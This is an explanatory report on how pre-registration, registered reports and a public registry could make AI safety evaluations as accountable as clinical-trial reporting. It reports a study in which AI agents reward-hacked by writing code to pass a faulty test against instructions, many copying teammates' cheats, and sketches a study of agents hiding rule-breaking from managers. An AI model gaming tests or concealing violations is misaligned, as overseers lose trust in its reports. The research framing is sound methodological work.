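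Bruckner's team also read the documents that sponsors had uploaded and found that 47 omitted data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked the files. On ClinicalTrials.gov, by contrast, staff review results before posting them, and DeVito and colleagues cite research suggesting that entries there are often more complete than journal articles. A duty to disclose test results therefore does much less good if nobody checks that the documents contain the results.

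By November, EMA had started to publish regular figures, which showed that fewer than 10% of due trials were missing results (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). This is hard to reconcile with the 42% in Bruckner's own study. EMA may be counting documents that contain no real results, since regulators still do not seem to check the contents, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if each of the 47 inadequate documents belonged to a different one of the 98 trials, the other 51 trials, or 22% of the total, had posted nothing.

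Two other explanations seem plausible. Sponsors may have caught up over the summer, when EMA was sending more reminders and more trials were coming due. Some may also have had extensions that Bruckner's team could not see. An independent dashboard gives yet another rate, which Bruckner suggests may be due to missing data on extensions.

### What got results posted

British universities behaved differently on two registries at the same time. In 2018, researchers built a public tracker that named sponsors with results missing from the EU register, and in 2019 and 2020 a House of Commons committee pressed universities to report. Keestra and colleagues write that the universities had made "very strong progress" on the EU register since late 2018, and they credit the tracker, the European rules, and public, parliamentary and media attention. On ClinicalTrials.gov, where they faced little pressure,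 the same universities left 90% of their finished trials without results.

The universities were able to post results, so lack of ability does not explain the difference. Pressure may be only part of the explanation, because the EU rules applied only to trials on the EU register, and the two registries hold different kinds of trial.

Naming sponsors seems to achieve less on its own. The TrialsTracker for US trials also appeared in 2018, but the share of trials reported on time did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019. American sponsors had little reason to fear that the FDA would act on the tracker's findings, while British universities also had to worry about pressure from members of parliament.

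Reminders have also helped. Regulators in six European countries began reminding sponsors about missing results from older trials, and TranspariMED called this "remarkably successful", according to RAPS. A coalition of health groups, in a letter sent by Health Action International (2026), urged EMA to address missing results on CTIS. EMA has since added email reminders and better tools for national regulators to track late results. Months earlier, one regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not tell which results were overdue. If reminders work as well as these reports suggest, many sponsors had probably forgotten about their results rather than hidden them.

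Research funders can withhold money from researchers who don't report results, even for trials the law doesn't cover. Since January 2017, the US National Institutes of Health has required results to be reported for the trials it funds, whether or not FDAAA covers them. In France, a ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials, according to TranspariMED. There is little evidence so far on how much these funder rules increase reporting.

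### Why companies often did better than universities

After adjusting for differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials were about twelve times those for the quarter with the fewest. Citeline's *Pharma ‘Doing The Right Thing By Patients,’ Major Trial Transparency Study Finds* reported in 2018 that drug companies had also outperformed academics on the EU register.

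A large company can have specialists who file results many times a year, while at a university the duty can fall on a researcher who runs a single trial and then leaves. Califf and colleagues cite interviews with trial staff in which confusion about the requirements emerged as a leading obstacle and an experienced central office as a key to success. Academic careers also depend on journal articles, and journal editors who require registration do not require posted results. The University of Oxford's website carries a proposal for universities to appoint "transparency officers" to help researchers report.

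Companies probably also take the FDA more seriously because they need its approval to sell their drugs. When the FDA approves a drug, it often asks for further studies. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026).

Large AI developers, like drug companies, have the staff to meet a reporting deadline. Academics who test AI models are more like university researchers who run clinical trials, and would probably need reminders and administrative help as well as a rule.

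## What does pre-registering an AI evaluation involve, and what does it catch?

A law can make a developer publish a result, but the result may still mislead if the developer chose the prompts, the main measure or the scoring rule after seeing how the model did. Pre-registration is meant to expose such late choices. But readers cannot see evaluations that nobody registered, and because many AI tests take only minutes, a date on a plan does not prove that it came before the results.

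### From goals to a dated plan

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system. It has six phases, and registration comes at the end of the third.

In the first phase, evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, what they are testing and what would count as success, including how precise their estimate has to be. They also list their resources and the risks to the project. In the second phase, design, they compare the available methods, choose one, justify the choice and decide how they will analyse the data. A team testing a customer-service chatbot might commit to measuring the share of conversations in which the bot misstates the refund policy. In the third phase, the team writes a project plan, circulates it for comment and submits everything written so far to a repository that time-stamps it.

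Testing starts in the fourth phase, with pilot runs and then the full data collection. The evaluators analyze the data in the fifth. In the sixth, they draw conclusions and complete the registration by adding a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". Evaluators can change it after pilot runs. In the fifth phase, they can also look through the data for unexpected patterns and adjust the planned analysis before running it. An evaluator who wanted flattering results could use that opportunity to choose a method that produces them. PREP-Eval relies on the log of deviations to expose this, which works only if evaluators keep the log honestly and somebody compares the report with the plan, and few readers will do that, as with drug trials.

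Carro and colleagues think the protocol is most useful to small and medium-sized teams with no evaluation routine of their own, partly because planning exposes a bad design before anyone has paid for the data. They also suggest that the protocol could set the requirements in an evaluation contract. A contract may be the best way to enforce it, since a client can refuse a report that does not match the plan.

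### What the plan has to fix

PREP-Eval is general, and researchers could follow all its stages but still leave out details that change the result. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on AI agents that covers those details.

| What the plan records | What a researcher could otherwise do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and, for a model reached over the internet, the date of access | Switch versions after seeing the first results |
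| Every prompt, word for word | Reword the prompt until the expected answer appears |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), and limits on length and retries | Rerun the model until its answers look right |
| The model that scores the responses, its version and its instructions | Change to a judge that gives better scores |
| Rules for excluding refusals and malformed responses | Drop the inconvenient ones |
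| The main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold | Lead with whichever measure came out best |
| How many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilots | Present the survivor of a long search as a first attempt |

The last row matters most for AI, where piloting takes almost no effort. Vaccaro writes that a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected result.

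Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows why the list has to be so long. Its 2,430 versions combine nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means the anchor had no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1. Only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis, so a plan that fixed only the analysis would have left 1,215 versions to choose from.

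Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models and between questions, and Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration rather than a study of anchoring. But it does show how selective reporting can look thorough. A researcher could pick three models from different companies whose results happen to agree, and report that the effect holds "across three models". The template requires researchers to list every model and prompt variant beforehand and report them all. They can register hundreds of versions, as long as they also say how they will combine the results.

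### How many clean runs are enough

An evaluation meant to support a decision also needs a decision rule, such as "the model passes if none of its 300 responses is harmful". The plan must specify what counts as harmful, the number of tests and what the developer may claim if the model passes.

The last of these is a matter of arithmetic. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

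(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of under 0.001% needs about 300,000. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven were big enough to support the 1% claim, and none were big enough for the 0.1% claim. Kaur concludes that developers should stop relying on clean benchmark results for the rarest harms and provide other kinds of evidence.

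The formula also assumes that *n* includes every run. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If its developer can run ten separate sets of 300 and report only the best, the chance that at least one set has no failures rises to about 40%. Registering the number of tests and the stopping point makes the 3/*n* claim believable.

The tests must also be independent, but prompts written from a shared template are not. As a rough correction, Kaur divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the claim weakens from "under 1%" to "under 2%".

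Evaluators should also specify in the plan what they will count. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur notes that readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

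Pre-registering an evaluation doesn't help if the test would miss a dangerous model. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds.

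The same arithmetic applies to critics who report only a model's failures. Suppose testers want to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, and they find one harmful response in 520 prompts. That is evidence for the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times. If the testers published the one failure without the number of prompts, it would suggest the higher rate.

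Kaur proposes four reforms. Developers would register the harms they are testing for, the failure rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and what result would change their decision. They would report the claim that a result supports, not just that they saw no harmful outputs. Independent bodies would keep test sets that developers cannot train on, and outside evaluators would judge whether a test's design is good enough for the claim. The first two reforms require little extra work, since developers already have most of the information.

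### Six models and a log of nine changes

Gringras registered the study of scaffolds on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository run independently of the researchers who use it. The plan specified the hypotheses, statistical model, scoring rules and a two-percentage-point margin within which Gringras would treat a scaffold as making no practical difference.

Across four benchmarks, the scaffold that splits questions into parts lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. The scaffold that lets a model reason and use simple tools in steps lowered it by 0.8 points, as did the one that adds a second model as critic. With so many responses, even an effect that small was statistically significant, so a researcher without a registered margin could have announced that all three scaffolds make models less safe. Under the registered margin, Gringras reported the two with the smaller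 drops as equivalent to no scaffold. Only one of the plan's four predictions about individual benchmarks came true.

The paper includes a log of nine differences between the plan and the study. Gringras marks four as resolved, meaning that the final version does what the plan said. The remaining five include a sixth model added after registration, a different statistical model, and a configuration error that set the limit on response length too low. Gringras planned to try 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of analytic choices but ran 18 in the main check and 384 in an exploratory one. These changes seem unlikely to have produced the 7.3-point effect, which was significant in all 18 combinations in the main check. They matter more for the 0.8-point effects, which lost significance when Gringras left out one of the models.

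A more serious change is missing from the log, although the paper explains it elsewhere. The questions Gringras registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after data collection had begun and kept the old ones as a control. The only successful prediction and the finding that one scaffold moved two models in opposite directions both concern the replacement questions. The reason for the swap is convincing, but those results deserve a little less confidence than the rest. The episode also shows that registration can commit a researcher to a test without revealing that it measures the wrong thing.

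Gringras also registered a second, smaller experiment but followed that plan less closely. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests. The paper presents the results as purely descriptive. Without the registered plan, readers could not have known that the experiment was originally designed as a formal test.

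### Seventeen experiments on cheating

Pre-registration can also constrain research that finds something alarming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 registered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to report a task they could not complete. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

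In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later experiment, where agents could read their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid later tested Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for the result. The paper reports the unremarkable results as well as the striking ones. For example, a chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it). When agents in large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

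Vaid reports making some changes during the study. Software flagged possible cheats, and AI readers checked the flags without knowing which condition each agent had been in. Only 78% of the flags were right in the first experiment, so Vaid revised the software, and accuracy rose above 99% in the next six. Vaid also planned the pooled analysis only after running the experiments, and treats the registered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory evidence. This distinction is useful because the pooled figures depend on the method. The odds of cheating were 119 times higher among agents who had seen an accepted cheat by one method, and 63 times higher by another. Both effects are enormous, but the exact number is not very meaningful.

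Vaid's registration is weaker than Gringras's because the protocols were saved in the project's own repository, which will become public only when a journal publishes the article. Until then, readers have to trust that each plan came first, and even afterwards the dates will come from a record that Vaid controlled. The total of 20,111 also leaves out pilot sessions, which Vaccaro's template would require.

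### Surprises and short-lived models

Vaccaro argues that registration does not prevent exploration, because researchers can report a surprise as exploratory and then register a new experiment to test it. This responds to a common worry that researchers bound to a plan might ignore unexpected behaviour, which has led to some of the most important findings about AI models.

In Vaid's first team experiment, a third of agents cheated in the opening round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A follow-up experiment, which took little time to register, traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who did not read it.

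Red-teaming is harder to pre-register because a skilled attacker chooses each prompt based on the last response. A plan cannot list those prompts, but it can set the number of attackers, how long they have, when they stop and what counts as success. Vaccaro's template also allows staged plans with rules for changing course, such as making the questions harder if a pilot model gets more than 90% right. Kaur adds that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so a team wanting stronger evidence has to repeat the campaign with different people.

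Another objection is that models change so fast that the developer may have replaced one by the time a careful plan is ready. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such changes among the threats to replication, since a service may give different outputs after an update and the original version may no longer be available. In a related problem, Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because the service had supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the Gemini 3 Pro named in the protocol.

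Evaluations are still worth registering despite this, though it is a good reason to record the model version and keep the raw responses. Gringras could identify the 2,000 responses as wrong because the protocol specified which model should have produced them. Registration also need not take long for a developer that runs similar tests on every release, because it can register one standard plan and then submit only the changes. Losing access to a model makes replication harder whether or not the evaluation was registered.

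Some computer scientists would prefer to publish code, because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. Vaccaro answers that shared code reproduces only the version of the experiment the researcher kept, without the prompts and models they tried and dropped, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to look for alternatives.

### Testing first and registering afterwards

The most difficult objection is that a tester can run the evaluation, see the result and then register a plan that predicts it. Vaccaro quotes a version of this from the economist John Horton and two colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a result they like.

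That reply explains why a safeguard is needed but not why this one would work. Vaccaro's template adds two protections by requiring researchers to disclose their pilots and declare that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, but a colleague or dated logs could expose those specific false statements. Honest researchers are probably the larger part of the problem, and having to count their pilots may be enough to stop them fooling themselves.

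A time stamp from an independent service proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that it was written before there were any results. That order is easier to check in a drug trial, because recruiting patients takes months and leaves records with many people. An AI test may leave records only with the tester and the company that runs the model.

A registration date is better evidence that the plan came before the testing if someone else controls when testing can start. If outside evaluators register their plan before the developer gives them access to an unreleased model, they cannot already have tested it, and the developer's records can confirm when access began. They could still have rehearsed on an earlier model, so they would also need to disclose their pilots. Academics can get some of the same benefit by registering a plan before a model's public release.

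Developers cannot bind themselves in this way, because they have the model throughout its training and test it constantly. They could come closest by registering the plan before the final version exists and disclosing which earlier tests shaped it. An external team working inside the company could confirm the order of events.

Registering a plan early can also reveal too much. A developer that reads an evaluator's questions in advance could train the model to pass them, and a public plan for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons might itself be dangerous. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the plan private and publishing only its hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the plan would produce a different hash, so anyone can check that the plan released later is the original. But an evaluator could publish hashes of ten different plans and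 reveal only the one that fits the results. To prevent this, the service that stores the hashes has to show how many each evaluator has submitted.

### Uneven support among evaluation specialists

Specialists who set standards for evaluation use pre-registration themselves but have been slower to ask it of others. In 2026 a project called Evals-Consensus sought agreement on good practice using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions and sees how the group responded. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as in effect following a pre-registered protocol. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises the resulting guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. That summary does not list registering a plan, although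 "documenting" could include it.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used a pre-registered method to review 52 papers on evaluation practice. They also included pre-registration of an evaluation's design in their list of what a full report should cover. But their public database of results for 5,816 models leaves commitments made before testing to separate registration systems. They reasoned that evaluators would not fill in fields for things that leave no published trace, and that requiring them to would put people off.

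They may be right about what evaluators will accept. In their database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt format. If a report omits those settings, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators followed their plan.

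## Could AI safety studies be accepted for publication before their results are known?

A journal can reject a pre-registered evaluation because the result is dull, even if the team followed its plan exactly. With a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish before there is a result. Psychologists have found that hypotheses are supported about half as often in registered reports as in ordinary papers, which suggests that the format reduces selective reporting. Registered reports would suit many academic studies of AI safety, though few venues offer them for such work. They would do little to reduce selective reporting in developers' system cards, which no journal reviews.

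### Two rounds of review

In the first stage, authors submit their research question, proposed methods and any preliminary evidence. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods could answer it. If they are satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the outcome as long as the authors do the study as agreed. The authors then collect the data and write up the results. In the second stage, reviewers assess only whether the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly, according to *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes the format.

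The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now accept them. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that authors can make only minor changes to an accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval. They can still add exploratory analyses in the second stage.

Ordinary pre-registration does not oblige a journal to accept a study before its results are known. In *A vaccine against bias*, Chambers recalls submitting a first scientific paper in 1999. One reviewer called the methods solid but the findings unimportant, and the editor rejected the paper. Pre-registering the study would not have helped, because nobody doubted the methods. Chambers later helped to develop registered reports.

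### Do authors save the format for doubtful ideas?

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is less selective reporting. But authors may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since they need guaranteed publication less when they expect a striking result. Many early registered reports were also replications, which researchers often attempt because they suspect the original finding is wrong. *Registered Reports*, by Nosek and Lakens, introduced a special issue of 15 such articles.

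Some arithmetic suggests that riskier hypotheses cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that a study detects a real effect 90% of the time, which is optimistic for psychology, and finds a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If a fraction *t* of hypotheses are true, the share that succeed is

0.9*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

The registered reports' 44% success rate fits a *t* of about 0.46. But no value of *t* gives 96%, because only 90% of the tests would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as success, which makes a high rate somewhat easier to reach honestly. Even so, some failures probably went unpublished or became successes during the analysis.

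*Registered reports: an early example and analysis* is a smaller comparison that addresses the problem of riskier hypotheses more directly. It covers 60 papers from parapsychology, which studies claims such as extrasensory perception. If the claimed powers do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4%), which is within the margin of error of 5%. In the other papers, 66 of 232 were (28.4%). Both groups studied similar topics, so the hypotheses in the registered reports were probably not much less plausible. However, more careful researchers may have preferred the format, which could explain some of the difference.

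Registered reports also seem to be better studies. The Center for Open Science describes an observational study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, half by the same lead authors and half on similar topics in the same journals. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. They scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and slightly higher on novelty, so there is little sign that the format makes research less novel.

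This comparison did not assign papers to the two formats at random, and some of the people who ran it worked at the Center. Nosek's *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) proposed a randomised trial, but its results do not seem to be out yet. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research on registered reports in psychology, still found only limited evidence.

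### Registration without a promise to publish

The evidence for ordinary pre-registration is weaker. Vaccaro cites Scheel and colleagues' result as an early sign that pre-registration works, but that result concerns registered reports. In 193 psychology studies with an ordinary pre-registration, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without one. Both figures are well below 96% partly because they count many results per paper, not just the first hypothesis. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. But journals chose among these studies after seeing the results, so they may have filtered out any extra negative results that pre-registration produced.

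Economists have found that the detail of the plan matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had pre-registered 83 of the trials, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan, because the profession's main registry makes one optional. Registration alone did not seem to reduce publication bias or p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant). Trials with an analysis plan showed less of both, at least around the 5% significance threshold.

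Brodeur and colleagues warn that this pattern might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. They also call their own study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before running any analyses.

Researchers often depart from their plans too. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that a team led by the psychologist Peter Clayson checked 385 pre-registrations and registered reports for studies of the brain's electrical activity. Only 92 had so far led to published papers, and only 15 of those fully followed the plan. Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes, and he does not suspect fraud. The figures combine the two formats, so they do not show whether a journal's review of the plan improves compliance.

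### Ten proposals and three results papers

Machine-learning researchers have already tried registered reports. NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, hosted "pre-registration" workshops in 2020 and 2021 that accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that these were really registered reports. In *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, complained that the field rewards papers for beating the best benchmark score. Researchers therefore leave out their failures, and other groups unknowingly repeat them.

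In 2021, authors had to submit a plan of up to five pages by 19 September and received a decision by 22 October, according to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*. They presented their plans in December and had until May 2022 to submit the results. A second review then checked whether they had made a good-faith attempt to run the experiments.

The first workshop led to 23 full papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Most were on technical subjects such as object detection and video generation. The second accepted ten proposals, but its proceedings contain results for only three, according to the listing in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or given up after disappointing results.

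In-principle acceptance commits the journal to publishing, but authors can still withdraw. Outsiders can count the seven missing papers only because the workshop published its list of accepted proposals, and a journal could do the same. NeurIPS does not seem to have hosted a third workshop. Some software-engineering conferences, such as Mining Software Repositories, have run registered-report tracks for several years.

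### Where a safety team could submit in 2026

*Nature* used to limit registered reports to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. It now accepts them in every discipline it covers and for studies that do not test a hypothesis, such as comparisons of methods, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. An AI safety study could presumably qualify, but *Nature* is highly selective and unlikely to publish routine safety tests.

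Researchers often submit language model studies to natural language processing (NLP) conferences, which seem less open to the format. ACL Rolling Review, the field's main reviewing system, requires long papers to describe completed work, which appears to rule out submitting a plan alone. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) urged the field to adopt registered reports but noted that no NLP journal was known to offer them.

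The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, has not announced that it will offer registered reports. It seeks more negative results and welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, but it rejects without review evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do unless they also advance theory.

Others have suggested the idea. A commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon*, an early announcement of the journal, saw some value in a similar approach for expensive computational experiments. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes linking a database of plans to a journal that would guarantee publication. No venue dedicated to AI safety seems to offer this yet.

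### A study of concealment in two stages

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI agents hide their own rule-breaking. It designs an office task that an agent can finish faster by breaking a rule, then has the agent write a report for its manager. The main outcome is how often agents that broke the rule leave this out of the report.

In the first stage, a reviewer who knows Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of scheming research would probably ask for a control condition. Agents leave many things out of reports, so the team should also measure how often the agents omit innocent events of similar importance. If the agents omit 30% of violations and 28% of innocent events, there is little evidence of concealment. The team can still add the control at this stage, whereas after the experiment a reviewer could only point out that it was missing.

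The plan should also include checks that do not depend on the study's answer. For example, the agent must be able to state the rule when asked, and the scoring method must catch omissions the team has planted in sample reports. If those checks fail, the journal can fairly reject the paper, because the study could not have answered its question.

If the checks succeed, the journal publishes the paper whether agents conceal 40% of violations or none. The team can include an alarming transcript as an exploratory finding, and reviewers can require the team to report how many runs produced nothing similar.

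Registered reports also reduce the incentive to run a test before registering it. A researcher who mainly wants a publication gains little from doing so, because the result does not affect acceptance and reviewers may change the design anyway. Running the test early can still benefit someone who wants a particular result, such as a developer who wants a model to look safe or a campaigner who wants it to look dangerous.

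### Slow reviews and public plans

Review can take so long that the model is out of date before testing starts. The ordinary papers in the comparison of 193 pairs took about nine months on average from submission to acceptance. Psychologists also worry about delay, which is one of ten objections that Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) try to answer in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*.

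Review can be much faster, though. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop took 33 days to decide on its proposals. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, perhaps with a bonus for each week they finish ahead of a nominal four-week deadline, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*. Payment may also make it easier to find qualified reviewers. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* says registered reports are harder to run than ordinary pre-registration because they require finding such reviewers.

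Authors can also plan for delay by committing to a rule for choosing models instead of naming them. They might promise to test whichever public model from each of four developers is newest on the day the journal accepts the plan. This works less well if the new models differ enough to make the test obsolete, for instance because they recognise it as a test.

Results-blind review is a faster alternative, which the *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends for research on search engines and similar systems. Researchers finish the study and submit the paper with its results hidden, and reviewers see the results only after deciding whether to accept it in principle. A team could therefore test a model in the week of its release. Reviewers can't reject the paper for dull results, but the researchers already know what they found, so they may have chosen their analysis in light of the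 results or decided not to submit at all. Pre-registering the study would make it easier to detect an analysis chosen this way.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint of every submission and posts manuscripts on its website while they are under review. If it applied those rules to registered reports, developers could read a test before anyone ran it. Keeping plans private would help, but reviewers would still see them, and some of the best-qualified reviewers work for the companies whose models are being tested. The journal's editors and advisers include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

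### Reports that no journal reviews

Developers can publish their own system cards, so they gain little from a journal's promise to publish. Academics gain much more from it, especially when their results are unremarkable. Registered reports would therefore probably do more to correct an excess of alarming findings from academics than an excess of reassuring findings from developers.

A developer could still use the first stage of a registered report by asking outside reviewers to approve a test plan before the final model exists and promising to publish the results whatever they are. No journal would enforce that promise, so the reviewers would need a contract that lets them publish the results themselves.

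## What would a public registry of AI evaluations have to record?

When a system card leaves out a test, readers cannot tell whether the developer never ran it or ran it and disliked the result. A public registry would settle this if each entry recorded that the test had begun, exactly what it covered and when the result was due. As of December 2026, there seems to be no registry of all the AI evaluations that are started. Existing databases collect models, published results or incidents, so a test with an unpublished result does not appear in them.

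### When silence pays

Economists have worked out when a company can hide bad news by saying nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) traces the basic argument to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Suppose that a safety test gives a score of 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, and that a higher score means a safer model. Everyone knows that every developer has run the test. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and it wants its model to look as safe as possible.

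If every developer stayed silent, readers would value each model at the average, 50. A developer with 100 would therefore gain by publishing. Once the developers with 100 have published, a silent developer must have 0 or 50, so readers value silence at 25, and a developer with 50 gains by publishing too. That leaves only the developers with 0, so readers value silence at 0. Economists call this unravelling. It reveals all the results without any law, because the worst performers gain nothing by hiding.

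Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave a reason why this often fails, which is that outsiders may not know whether there is any news to disclose. Suppose that only half of developers have run the test and nobody knows which half. Out of every six developers, three have not tested, and the other three have scores of 0, 50 and 100. The developers with 50 and 100 publish. The silent group then contains three untested models, worth 50 on average, and one model that scored 0, so readers value silence at

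(3 × 50 + 0) / 4 = 37.5.

The developer with a result of 50 still prefers to publish, but the developer with a result of 0 now withholds it, because readers can't tell that developer apart from those who never tested. Readers value all of these developers' models at 37.5, which is 37.5 points too high for the model that scored 0 and 12.5 points too low for the untested ones. A registry would show who ran the test, so readers would value a model with a registered test but no published result at 0 and an untested model at 50. This gives developers who haven't run the test a reason to support a registry.

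Critics who want models to look dangerous do the reverse, publishing scores of 0 and 50 and withholding scores of 100. Readers who understood this would estimate a silent critic's model at 62.5, but they cannot tell whether the critic found the model safe or never tested it.

Readers are less suspicious of missing information than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender could reveal a piece of information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't shown, at least without repeated feedback. A registry should therefore publicly mark a missing result as overdue instead of relying on readers to notice the gap.

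A developer can also have an innocent reason for staying silent. Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the developer, a result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits to Jovanovic and Verrecchia. In the example, suppose that publishing gives away trade secrets worth 60 points to the developer. A developer that scored 50 would then stay silent even though everyone knew it had tested, and readers who treated its silence as a 0 would be wrong. Registration alone cannot fix this, so an entry also needs a field for the reason a result is missing.

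### The contents of an entry

The example below is an invented entry for a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Field | Example | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 14 of an unreleased model, with a hash of its files | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
| Test and test version | 120 hacking tasks, version 2.1; main measure is the share solved | Whether the developer dropped tasks or switched the measure |
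| Purpose | Find out whether the model can break into a company network without human help | Whether later claims go beyond the test |
| Planned elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks, with hacking tools and ten attempts per task | Whether a low score could reflect a lack of effort |
| Decision it informs | Release without extra safeguards only if the model solves fewer than 12 tasks | Whether the developer moved the threshold |
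| Start date | 2 March | Whether the entry came before the testing |
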